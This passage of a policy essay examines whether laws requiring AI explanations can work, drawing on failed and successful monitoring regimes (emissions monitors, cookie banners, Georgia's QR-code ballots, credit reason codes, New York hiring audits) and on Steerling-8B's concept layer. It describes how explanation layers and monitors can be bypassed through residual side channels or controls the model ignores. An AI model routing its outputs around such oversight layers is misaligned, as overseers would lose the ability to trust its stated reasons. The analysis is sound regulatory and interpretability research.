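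However, penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for breaking the limit, so a plant that couldn't meet the limit had little to lose by misreporting. The plants also ran their own monitors, much as polluting factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay their own auditors. Karplus and colleagues recommended clearer reporting rules, monitors on every working boiler and heavier penalties for false data. Since January 2017, Chinese courts have been able to treat tampering with automatic monitors at major polluters as a crime.

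### Tracking after a refusal

European and British law requires websites to get consent before they store or read anything on a visitor's device that the service doesn't strictly need. This mainly affects cookies, small files that let a company recognize the same browser. Websites ask for consent with a banner. When a visitor clicks "Reject all", the banner disappears, and most people would take this to mean the site won't track them.

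*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) measured tracking when a visitor ignores, accepts or refuses a cookie banner. In May 2026 an automated browser in the UK tried 3,000 sites ranging from very popular to obscure, reached 2,061 of them and found a banner on 1,058. It tried to open each site with a banner three times, with its memory wiped each time. It ignored the banner on the first visit, accepted on the second and refused on the third. On each visit it stayed for at least a minute and recorded every request to an address on standard lists of trackers.

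Sites averaged 43.4 tracker requests when the visitor made no choice, 218.5 after the visitor accepted, and 44.5 after the visitor refused. Refusing therefore prevented nearly all of the increase that came with accepting, but it did not stop the tracking that had started before the visitor made a choice. Of the 602 sites where the browser managed to refuse, 375 (62%) made more tracker requests than on the visit with no choice, and 109 made fewer.

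The median rose only slightly, from 16 requests to 18, though the two figures cover slightly different sets of sites. The click itself may have caused some of the extra requests. Random variation between visits can't fully explain the increase, because it would produce about as many falls as rises.

Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite two earlier studies that counted cookies instead of requests. In a study of 97,000 EU websites, 65.4% of the sites with a reject option still set advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal. In the other, of almost 30,000 sites, 21.3% created cookies despite a refusal. The percentages evidently depend a lot on the method, but all of them are above 20%.

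Some site owners are presumably happy to ignore refusals, but the advertising system also makes refusals hard to honour. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), when a visitor opts out, a site usually still contacts advertising companies, tells them about the opt-out, and relies on them to discard the data. A site owner can therefore install a banner in good faith and send the data anyway. Trackers also complicate refusals by working across many sites. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) examines tracking cookies that companies reuse from one site to the next before the visitor has consented.

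Enforcement of cookie rules began with what regulators could see on the screen. In January 2022 the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them, and Google then added a "Reject all" button for European users. In September 2025 the same authority fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly because its site kept setting cookies after visitors had refused them. British law loosened in February 2026, and some low-risk uses, such as analytics that help improve a service, now need only clear information and a way to opt out.

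Many sites fall short of even ceremonial compliance. Clarke and Mehrnezhad judged that half the banners visibly broke the rules, usually by offering no direct way to refuse. An inspector can find these violations without technical equipment, yet they are still common years after the law took effect, which suggests that there is little inspection.

An interpretability law could lead to a similar control. Suppose the loan officer's screen has a box labelled "ignore postcode". Ticking it sends an instruction to the network, but the engineers never trained the network to follow that instruction, so postcode still affects the score while the box is ticked.

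### Text for the voter, a barcode for the scanner

In the 2010s, US election officials were replacing paperless voting machines, which left nothing to check if someone doubted the result. One replacement was the ballot-marking device, a touchscreen that prints the voter's choices on paper for a separate scanner to count. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes some devices that fill in the bubbles of an ordinary ballot and others that print the choices as plain text or encode them in a barcode or QR code.

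Georgia's ballot-marking devices print both text and a QR code. The state adopted them under the Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 316*, a 2019 act that has ballot scanners count the votes. Georgia Code's *Requirements for Electronic Ballot Marking* calls for a paper ballot marked with the voter's choices "in a format readable by the elector". Voters can read the text, but the scanner counts the QR code, which they can't read. Opponents argue that the system therefore breaks the requirement, since voters can't check the part that determines the count.

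One way a faulty or hacked device could misrecord a vote is by printing the right name beside a QR code for someone else. Even a careful voter would miss this, but officials would find it if they counted the text by hand and compared the totals. Georgia counted about five million presidential ballots by hand in November 2020, and the result stood. This is good evidence that the text and codes matched in that election.

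The device could also put the wrong name in both the text and the code. A hand count would then agree with the scanners, and only the voter could notice the error. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested how often voters notice such errors in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020). They bought used voting machines on eBay, altered them to change one choice on every printout, and set up a mock polling place in two Michigan libraries. The 241 participants voted on 13 real contests from the 2018 midterms and believed the study was about the usability of a new machine.

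Ninety-one participants voted without any special prompting. About 40% of them looked at the printout for two seconds or more, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. The experiment altered readable text, not a vote barcode, so these figures apply to errors that voters have some chance of catching.

Bernhard and colleagues also worked out how many complaints an attack would cause. Take a contest with a 1% margin and polling places with 1,000 voters each, so that the leader is ahead by 10 votes at each. Switching a vote moves the margin by two, so five switched votes erase the lead. If a share *r* of voters notice and correct the error, the attacker must alter 5/(1 − *r*) ballots for five to survive, and

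complaints per polling place = 5*r* / (1 − *r*)

If 80% of voters correct the error, each polling place gets 20 complaints, which might lead to an investigation. If 20% do, it gets 1.25. At the 6.6% found in the experiment, the formula gives about one complaint for every three polling places, which officials would probably attribute to voters' own mistakes.

Prompting helped only if it came at the right moment. Neither a sign above the scanner nor a reminder at check-in made a measurable difference, and 11 of the 30 people who voted with the sign there didn't notice it. When poll workers spoke to voters after the ballot had printed, about 14% reported the error. The highest rate, 86%, was among 21 people who carried a written list of candidates to vote for and were asked by a poll worker whether they had checked each selection. Real voters could bring such a list, but few elections depend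 on it.

*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) reports that voters mostly can verify the ballots printed by ballot-marking devices (BMDs), but mostly don't. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) explains how this affects audits. Officials can hand-check a sample of printouts to confirm an outcome, but if voters never checked those printouts, they aren't a trustworthy record of what the voters wanted.

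A loan officer reading an explanation is in a worse position than these voters, who knew whom they had chosen and could have checked the paper against their choice. The officer has no independent knowledge of why the network refused the applicant, so reading the explanation more carefully would not help.

Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to ban the QR codes starting in July 2026. The same changes to the Georgia Code require a visible watermark on the ballot paper, which helps show that a ballot is genuine but not that its text matches its code. Lawmakers then failed to find a replacement for the codes. ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026) reports that in June 2026 lawmakers postponed the ban until 2028, partly because a change so close to the election might cause confusion at the polls. They also added hand recounts for certain statewide offices,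 but only for the top two contests on the ballot and only if the margin is within half a percentage point.

*Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (Groves, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the executive director of Georgia's State Election Board asked the US Justice Department to give the state six months to stop counting with QR codes. Groves notes that security experts have found vulnerabilities in the machines but that nothing indicates tampering during an election. Guidance from the federal election agency is unlikely to settle the dispute soon, because the firing of all its commissioners left it without a quorum, as *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency* (Huseman, 2026) reported in July.

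### Where the link broke

The four cases differ in where the instrument stopped, or could stop, describing the machine. An interpretability layer could fail at any of these four points.

| Case | Where the link broke | Independent check | The same break in the lender's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesels | The controls worked fully only under test | Driving on ordinary roads | The bars match the score on the regulator's samples but not on customers' applications |
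| Chinese monitors in key regions | At the sensor, or in boilers that had none | Satellite readings | The "income" bar no longer measures income, or leaves out what drives the score |
| Cookie banners | Behind the interface | Recording the browser's traffic | The officer ticks "ignore postcode" and the score still depends on it |
| Georgia's ballots | Between two parallel records, though nobody has found a mismatch | Counting the text by hand | One component writes the reasons and another computes the score |

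A check that detects one of these failures can miss the others. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed Volkswagen. Inspecting a banner's buttons doesn't show a regulator which requests the browser sends. A hand count can reveal a QR code that disagrees with the text, but not a name that the device recorded incorrectly in both the code and the text. If a statute prescribes a single check for interpretability layers, developers will have reason to pass that check and less reason to prevent the failures it misses.

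All four checks use something outside the instrument: exhaust on a road, gas in the atmosphere, traffic from a browser, ink on paper. The lender's regulator has no such outside record of the network's reasons. It would have to alter the network or its inputs and see how the score changes, much as regulators test a car's diagnostics by implanting a fault and checking whether the warning light comes on. The satellite and the road test didn't need the operator's cooperation, but a regulator can't alter the inside of a private model without the developer's permission or a legal right of access.

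### Deceit and poor design

Volkswagen is the only one of the four cases in which deceit is beyond dispute, because the company admitted it. Some Chinese plants probably falsified readings, but the evidence is statistical and doesn't identify which ones. Some websites ignore cookie refusals on purpose, and others do so because their owners trusted a faulty banner supplier. Both can produce the same traffic, so the measurements don't separate them. Georgia's QR codes are a design weakness, but officials chose them openly.

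In the previous section's terms, Volkswagen is an example of policy-practice decoupling because the company did not do what the rule required. Georgia is closer to means-ends decoupling. The state installed devices that print readable ballots, but reading a ballot doesn't confirm how the scanner will count it. Heavy fines may deter other companies from doing what Volkswagen did, but fixing Georgia's problem requires a different ballot. Fining individual websites would help only where the owner can control what the advertising companies do with the data, or can stop sending it to them.

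The difficulty of complying seems to matter as well. The Chinese comparison is the best evidence, because both kinds of region had the same monitors and ministry, but the new limit was four times stricter in one, and the mismatch appeared there. The regions differed in other ways too, so the stricter limit may not be the only explanation. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer who would lose a little accuracy by using a faithful layer is in the position of the plants with the looser limit. If keeping the reasoning readable meant giving up a tenfold gain in efficiency, the middle guess in the informal survey of safety researchers, the developer would be more like a plant that had to get down to 50.

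### The monitors that worked

These cases can't show how often instrument mandates fail, because people tend to remember and study the failures. Even here, the failures were partial. The BMW mostly kept within the limit on the same roads as the Volkswagens. Of the 590 sites where Clarke and Mehrnezhad could compare the two choices, 451 made fewer tracker requests when the visitor refused than when the visitor accepted.

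The monitors outside China's key regions are an example of a mandate that worked. Karplus and colleagues repeated their comparison with only the most isolated plants, those with at least 70% of the power capacity within 35 kilometres, so that other plants would disturb the satellite readings less. The monitors and the satellite then both showed a fall of about 27%. The researchers also tested a false deadline of July 2015, when no limit had changed, and found no comparable drop. Neighbouring factories, which the new limit didn't cover, showed no significant change either.

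The plants in these regions could meet their limit. Their hourly compliance was about 90% for a few months after the deadline and close to 100% by early 2015. They therefore had little to lose from accurate monitors, which gave the government reliable data on what the new limit had achieved.

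## What laws require of AI explanations and how firms have responded

Laws on explaining AI decisions call for transparency or reasons in general terms, with no numerical standard, and companies mostly decide for themselves what those terms mean in practice. China's sulphur dioxide limit, by contrast, was a number, so anyone with a trustworthy reading could tell whether a plant was meeting it.

### The legal texts in late 2026

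The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, so a European version of the lender's network would be high-risk. Under Article 13, the system's developer must make its operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, in this case the lender, so Article 13 doesn't entitle the applicant to any information.

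Article 86 lets applicants ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that applicants believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that July, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 13 among the duties that the proposal would postpone. While the amendment was still a proposal, the European Commission explained in slides reproduced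 in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that Article 86 might formally apply during the delay but would have no practical effect. No system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so applicants have no one to ask for an explanation under the article.

Under the older General Data Protection Regulation, Europeans subject to fully automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not suffice. Telling the person how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough.

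South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, including loan screening. Companies that provide such AI must have and carry out a plan to provide, "to the extent technically feasible", an explanation of its results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Even after that, a company that fails to provide the explanation can be fined under the Act only if it ignores an order to correct the problem.

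A committee appointed by India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, proposed seven principles for AI in finance in August 2025. Under one of them, "Understandable by Design", understandability should be a core feature of a system, not an afterthought. This is closer to a call for built-in interpretability than the other texts are, but it is a recommendation and isn't binding by itself. It also calls only for the institutions using the AI to understand its outcomes, not for borrowers to understand them.

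The oldest of these duties, and in one respect the strictest, comes from US credit law. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to send applicants they reject an adverse action notice that gives the reasons or explains how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires specific reasons, so it isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach the lender's qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Neither Article 13 nor the Korean Act spells out such a duty of accuracy.

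None of these texts specifies how a model must work internally, and no law in force anywhere appears to require a particular kind of interpretability layer. Article 13 does affect design, but it allows any architecture if the resulting system is transparent enough. Illinois goes further by restricting one input to employers' models. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*), but this rule doesn't require anyone to explain the model. Connecticut's new law will require employers to disclose automated hiring tools from October 2027, but legislators dropped an earlier version's duty to state the core reasons for an adverse decision.

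### Where the wording leaves room

Suppose the lender's loan officer looks at the two bars, "income" and "debts", and feels able to interpret the score. On a generous reading of Article 13, the system is then sufficiently transparent, even though postcode drove the result. A court might decide that interpreting an output means interpreting it correctly, but providers will have to guess which reading is right until the duty applies and someone brings a case.

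The lender could answer an Article 86 request with "The system produced a score, and our officer considered it together with your income and debts." Every word could be true, but the applicant would still not know about the postcode.

"To the extent technically feasible" has a worse problem, because what is feasible depends on the model the company picked. A lender that adds up points on a short scorecard can explain every decision, so it must. If it buys an opaque network instead, it can explain much less and may owe less as a result. Korean regulators could close this gap by treating a switch to a simpler model as feasible, but the phrase itself doesn't settle whether a switch counts.

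In the EU, much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, which two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft at the Commission's request. The Council of the EU document stresses that these standards are voluntary, but providers have a strong reason to follow them because those that do are legally presumed to comply. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half the members of the committee drafting the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. Some of this is unavoidable, since companies employ most of the people who know how the systems work. But it gives the regulated firms a say in what "sufficiently transparent" means well before the slower process Lauren Edelman described, in which judges come to defer to firms' own structures.

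Standards also need ways to measure the quality of explanations, and these may not include truthfulness. In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) examined measures that might suit the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. They looked at how much relevant detail an explanation covers, how clear it is and how useful it is for further explanations. They deliberately left out truthfulness because an explanation can be wrong and still be good, as many in the history of science were. That is a defensible use of the word "explanation", but a certificate based on it would let a provider pass with explanations that are clear, relevant and false.

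Companies further down the supply chain mostly check for paperwork. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires importers to verify that the provider has carried out the conformity procedure, drawn up the technical documentation and attached the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. Distributors check for the mark, the declaration and the instructions. Both must stop if they have reason to think the system breaks the rules, but neither has to find out whether its explanations are accurate. A determined authority could go further, because providers must keep their documentation for ten years and, on reasoned request, hand over whatever is necessary to demonstrate conformity.

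### Why a short explanation must be wrong somewhere

Better drafting can't remove all of the difficulty, because a short explanation of a complicated model can't be right about everything. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a mathematical version of this point. A model is a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is a simpler function *g* that approximates it. The complexity of *g*, written K(*g*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If people can follow at most *k* bits, the smallest error that any explanation they can follow could achieve is

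ε_f(k) = the lowest value of E(f, g) among all g with K(g) ≤ k

where E measures how far *f* and *g* disagree, either on average or on the worst input. Rao's result is that

ε_f(k) > 0 whenever k < K(f)

The proof for the worst input is by contradiction. If an explanation with fewer than K(*f*) bits never disagreed with the model, it would compute the same function and so be a program for *f* shorter than the shortest program for *f*. The proof for average error needs more care, because mistakes on inputs that never occur don't affect an average.

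This does not prove that the error matters in practice, since it could be tiny or occur only on some absurd application that nobody will ever submit. A regulator also cannot work out the bound for a particular lender, because there is no general procedure for computing K(*f*), and even a network with millions of weights might be computing something simple. Rao's definition also compares only outputs, so an explanation with no error could still be unfaithful to how the model produces them.

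Rao also shows that, for functions whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate, the complexity an explanation needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a lookup table that explains a loan model by dividing each input into ten bands needs 100 boxes for two inputs and ten billion for ten. But an explanation that has to hold only for applicants similar to one person can be much simpler. The theorem is therefore a bigger obstacle to explaining how the whole model works than to explaining a single refusal, which is what a borrower usually wants.

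From these results, Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error, and suggests that some current proposals implicitly require the impossible. The laws above mostly avoid requiring anything strictly impossible because they don't state how much error they allow.

Suppose the lender's network approves 9,000 of 10,000 applications. An "explanation" that predicts approval for everyone agrees with the network 90% of the time, but it is wrong about all 1,000 people the network refused. This would satisfy a law that required 90% agreement. A useful tolerance must therefore specify how many errors are allowed and whose cases count, and if the law sets no tolerance, the lender chooses both.

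An inspector can't prove a violation by finding a mistake in an explanation, because every short explanation has mistakes and the lender's lawyer can truthfully say so. The inspector can enforce only that an explanation exists and is readable, so a lender with a limited budget will sensibly spend it on those two things.

### Requiring a simpler model instead

A model small enough to fit on an index card is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from the computation. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement addressed to US policymakers, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes that regulators prohibit black-box models for high-stakes decisions unless it is impossible to build an equally accurate interpretable model. The rule would cover at least bail and parole, home loans, and many healthcare decisions. Rudin would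 allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate and for results that people can easily check.

Rudin distinguishes data that fit in a spreadsheet from raw data such as images, sound and text. Complex models help a great deal with raw data. Spreadsheet data are usually used to predict something uncertain, such as whether a person will commit another crime, and Rudin maintains that very simple models do this just as well. For example, Rudin's lab worked with neurologists to develop 2HELPS2B, which predicts seizures in critically ill patients. The doctor adds up points for features of the patient's brain recording and looks up the total in a small table.

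In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners held a competition on a problem much like our lender's, predicting loan defaults from credit histories. They told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible. According to Rudin, newer algorithms have produced models for the same data that fit on an index card and are as accurate as deep learning. If that holds for the lender's own data, the lender doesn't need a neural network or a layer to explain one.

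An index-card model would prevent most, but not all, of the failures discussed so far. One line on the card might be "area risk, 0 to 30 points", where a neural network computes the area risk from the postcode. The loan officer could follow every addition and still not know why the applicant's area scored 4. To prevent this, Rudin's rule would have to cover how the inputs are computed as well as how they are added.

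The phrase "equally accurate" is also vague. A lender that prefers its network could put little effort into a simple model, report that it did worse, and keep the network. The regulator would then have to show that a better simple model exists, using data that only the lender holds. The requirement again lacks an error tolerance, this time for how close two models' accuracy must be to count as equal. A difference of half a percentage point may be statistical noise in a hospital study but a lot of money across a million loans.

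Writing a technique into law also has a more general drawback. Developers are stuck with whatever looked best when the statute passed, and legislators have to amend it if researchers find a flaw. Regulators often prefer to set a result and let companies find the cheapest way to reach it. US emission limits, for example, cap pollution without prescribing the engine. But a rule about results needs a way to measure them, and no one has solved how to measure whether an explanation is true, whereas testing for nitrogen oxides is routine. The argument for leaving the method open is therefore weaker for AI explanations than for car emissions.

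Rudin's evidence makes a strong case for asking lenders to try a simple model first, although some of it comes from Rudin's own lab and one loan dataset doesn't settle the question for every lender. The case is much weaker for chatbots, because Rudin lists language generation among the tasks that benefit from ultra-complex models.

### Reason codes in credit

Adverse action notices are the best place to see what a duty to give true reasons produces, because US lenders have been writing them for half a century. Traditionally the lender used a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. To choose the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average:

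shortfall = average points for the factor − the applicant's points for it

The reasons given for a refusal are the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Regulation B's commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It accepts either the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants. The example below shows how an invented scorecard might treat one refused applicant.

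| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 90 | 15 | 130 | 55 |
| Debts | 85 | 95 | 10 | 110 | 25 |
| Postcode | 50 | 80 | 30 | 85 | 35 |

The applicant lost the most points on postcode when compared with people who just passed, but on income when compared with everybody. Both answers are arithmetically correct, and the commentary allows both methods. The notice could list all three factors, but if there were thirty, the choice of average could determine whether postcode appears.

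A neural network doesn't assign points to each input as a scorecard does, so the lender has to estimate what each input contributed. A common method, the Shapley value, starts from a comparison applicant and swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time. It repeats this in every possible order and averages the change in the score that each detail makes. Software then turns the inputs with the worst effects into numbered reason codes, and each code into a stock phrase. The result depends on the comparison applicant and on how the method treats inputs that are usually correlated, such as income and postcode. If the network has several hundred inputs, many will have to share a phrase.

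The stock phrases can also misstate why a lender denied an application. Regulation B's sample form lists about two dozen reasons, such as "Length of residence" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income", and has a blank line for others. None of the listed reasons covers where an applicant lives. If that was the reason for the denial and the lender's software can only pick from the list, it might pick "Length of residence" as the closest match. The applicant might then wait two years at the same address, apply again, and get the same answer. According to the regulation's notes, checking the closest reason on the form isn't enough if it isn't the factor the lender used.

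The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of these rules, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that they can't use a model if it is too opaque for them to give accurate and specific reasons. In Korea, by contrast, the duty to explain extends only as far as the model allows. The 2023 circular dealt with the sample form. The Bureau explained that if an algorithm turns someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a lawful reason to give. In January 2025 the Bureau reported that it had told some card lenders to test and validate their methods for picking reasons.

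In May 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice and announced that it would issue guidance more sparingly. It also cut back its supervision of lenders. A lender would be unwise to treat either circular as settled policy in late 2026. But the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary, not from the circulars, and those sources stand unless Congress or the Bureau formally changes them.

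There is very little public evidence about whether the reasons given in adverse action notices are true, even though the legal text is good and has been in practice for half a century. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the notices give the wrong reasons. Applicants can't tell from the letter, and researchers would need the lender's model to check.

### Hiring tools in New York City

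New York City's Local Law 144 requires a different kind of disclosure, but researchers have been able to study the response to it in detail. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated tool to make employment decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

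The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

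Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers that were not far from New York City and had either hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top internship providers. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case they had missed anything. They obtained audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

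The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software, and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". For this reason, they do not conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

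Many of the possible reasons for a missing audit are innocent. The employer may not use such a tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may still be looking for an auditor in what was then a new industry. It may have sent the notices by email, or put the audit on a page that the students didn't find. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers doing the same, even though the city hadn't brought any enforcement actions. If those tools were biased, their withdrawal may be a success, but a count of audits wouldn't show it.

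Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Employers have a clear incentive not to publish low ratios, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

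The lender would have the same incentive under an interpretability law. A layer that truthfully displayed "postcode: −1.4" would give evidence to anyone who suspected the lender of discriminating by neighbourhood. The studies of decoupling focused on rules that make work less efficient, but a faithful explanation can harm a firm even if it doesn't reduce accuracy. The lender could also try to escape the law altogether by arguing that the loan officer makes the final decision and the score is only one factor.

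A larger search for hiring audits had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and ended up with 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, but not all such software falls under the law, so these figures don't give a violation rate either. Many of the published audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and the researchers showed that including those applicants could often have pushed a ratio below 0.8. Some employers overwrote each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a standard format.

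The city had powers that the researchers lacked but made little use of them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Staff also hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

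Some of the 17 potential violations might not have proved to be actual violations. But both teams had the same public documents, so their findings differed because of how carefully they read them. A city that overlooks items missing from a published table is unlikely to notice false explanations from a neural network.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has also gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients that November, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. The firm advises companies in the city to inventory their automated hiring tools now and decide who will respond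 to the department's inquiries.

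## How predictions can go around a concept layer

Legislators who find "sufficiently transparent" too vague could require a particular design, such as a concept layer between a model's internal state and its output. The explanation would then be part of the computation, and an inspector could easily check that the layer exists. Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B is a good test because its developers published a long technical report in June 2026 that covers their mistakes as well as their results. Its concept layer affects what the model writes, but the layer's arithmetic would be correct even if the concepts had no effect on the output.

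In the first models with concept layers, every prediction had to go through the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a network that scores a picture for concepts such as "whiskers" and "tail". A second step then uses only those scores to decide whether the picture shows a cat. These models were less accurate than ordinary networks, because people can rarely list every concept a task needs. Researchers therefore added a side channel to carry information the concepts missed. This restored the accuracy but allowed the model to make predictions without using the concepts. In an extreme case the paper describes, one unlabelled number in the side channel holds the answer, and the last step copies it, which is easy to follow but uses none of the concepts.

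### Inside Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B's final internal state, *h*, is a list of 4,096 numbers for each word-piece. Just before the output, its concept module writes *h* as a sum of three lists of the same length:

h = k + u + e

The first part, *k*, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which Guide Labs named before training. They include "Infant feeding nutrition" and "Careers in sales and support". Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding. A small network reads *h* and gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, and *k* is the sum of the embeddings multiplied by their activations. The module builds *u* in the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which start without names and take on whatever content training gives them. The residual, *e*, is the remainder:

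e = h − k − u

With the output weights *W_y*, the logit for output *y* splits into three parts as well:

ℓ_y = k·W_y + u·W_y + e·W_y

Here the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The first two parts break down into one term per concept, so software can rank the concepts behind any passage. In Guide Labs' example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the top concepts for part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

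A language model produced the concept names by tagging millions of documents and labelling groups of similar tags. To check that the names made sense, Guide Labs showed people the words most typical of a concept and had them rate possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where each name came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. The test covered only 34 concepts, and although it shows that a name fits a group of words, it doesn't show that the model with the concept layer uses the concept.

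### What training rewards

Steerling-8B's training reduces a total penalty, or loss, that has four parts:

- The language-modelling loss penalizes wrong guesses about hidden words. The model makes these guesses from the full sum, *k* + *u* + *e*.
- The concept loss penalizes the known concepts for disagreeing with the labels on the training text. A label says that a passage contains a concept but not where, so one strong activation anywhere in the passage is enough.
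- The reconstruction loss pushes *u* towards whatever remains of *h* after subtracting the labelled concepts.
- The independence loss penalizes overlap between the information in *k* and in *u*.

Guide Labs also used residual dropout, which switches off parts of *e* at random during training so that the model can't depend on them.

For some of the time, training replaced the model's guesses about the known concepts with the correct labels. In a trial with a smaller model, Guide Labs phased the labels out completely instead of continuing to use them half the time. The model predicted text just as well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that its concepts matched their names less closely. When another language model rated how well each concept's favoured words matched its name, the average stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the labels stayed.

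### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. The table applies them to the lender's screen.

| Condition | What it requires | How the lender could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | A separate program draws the bars |
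| Agreement | The explanation predicts how the output will change when someone alters a variable | The screen implies a rise of 0.9 and the logit rises by 0.1 |
| Validity | The alterations are of a kind that training prepared the model for | The tester enters a salary far beyond any in the training data |
| Interpretation | Each name accurately describes what its variable encodes | The "income" variable also carries information about postcode |
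| Coverage | The variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | The residual decides the refusal and the screen omits it |

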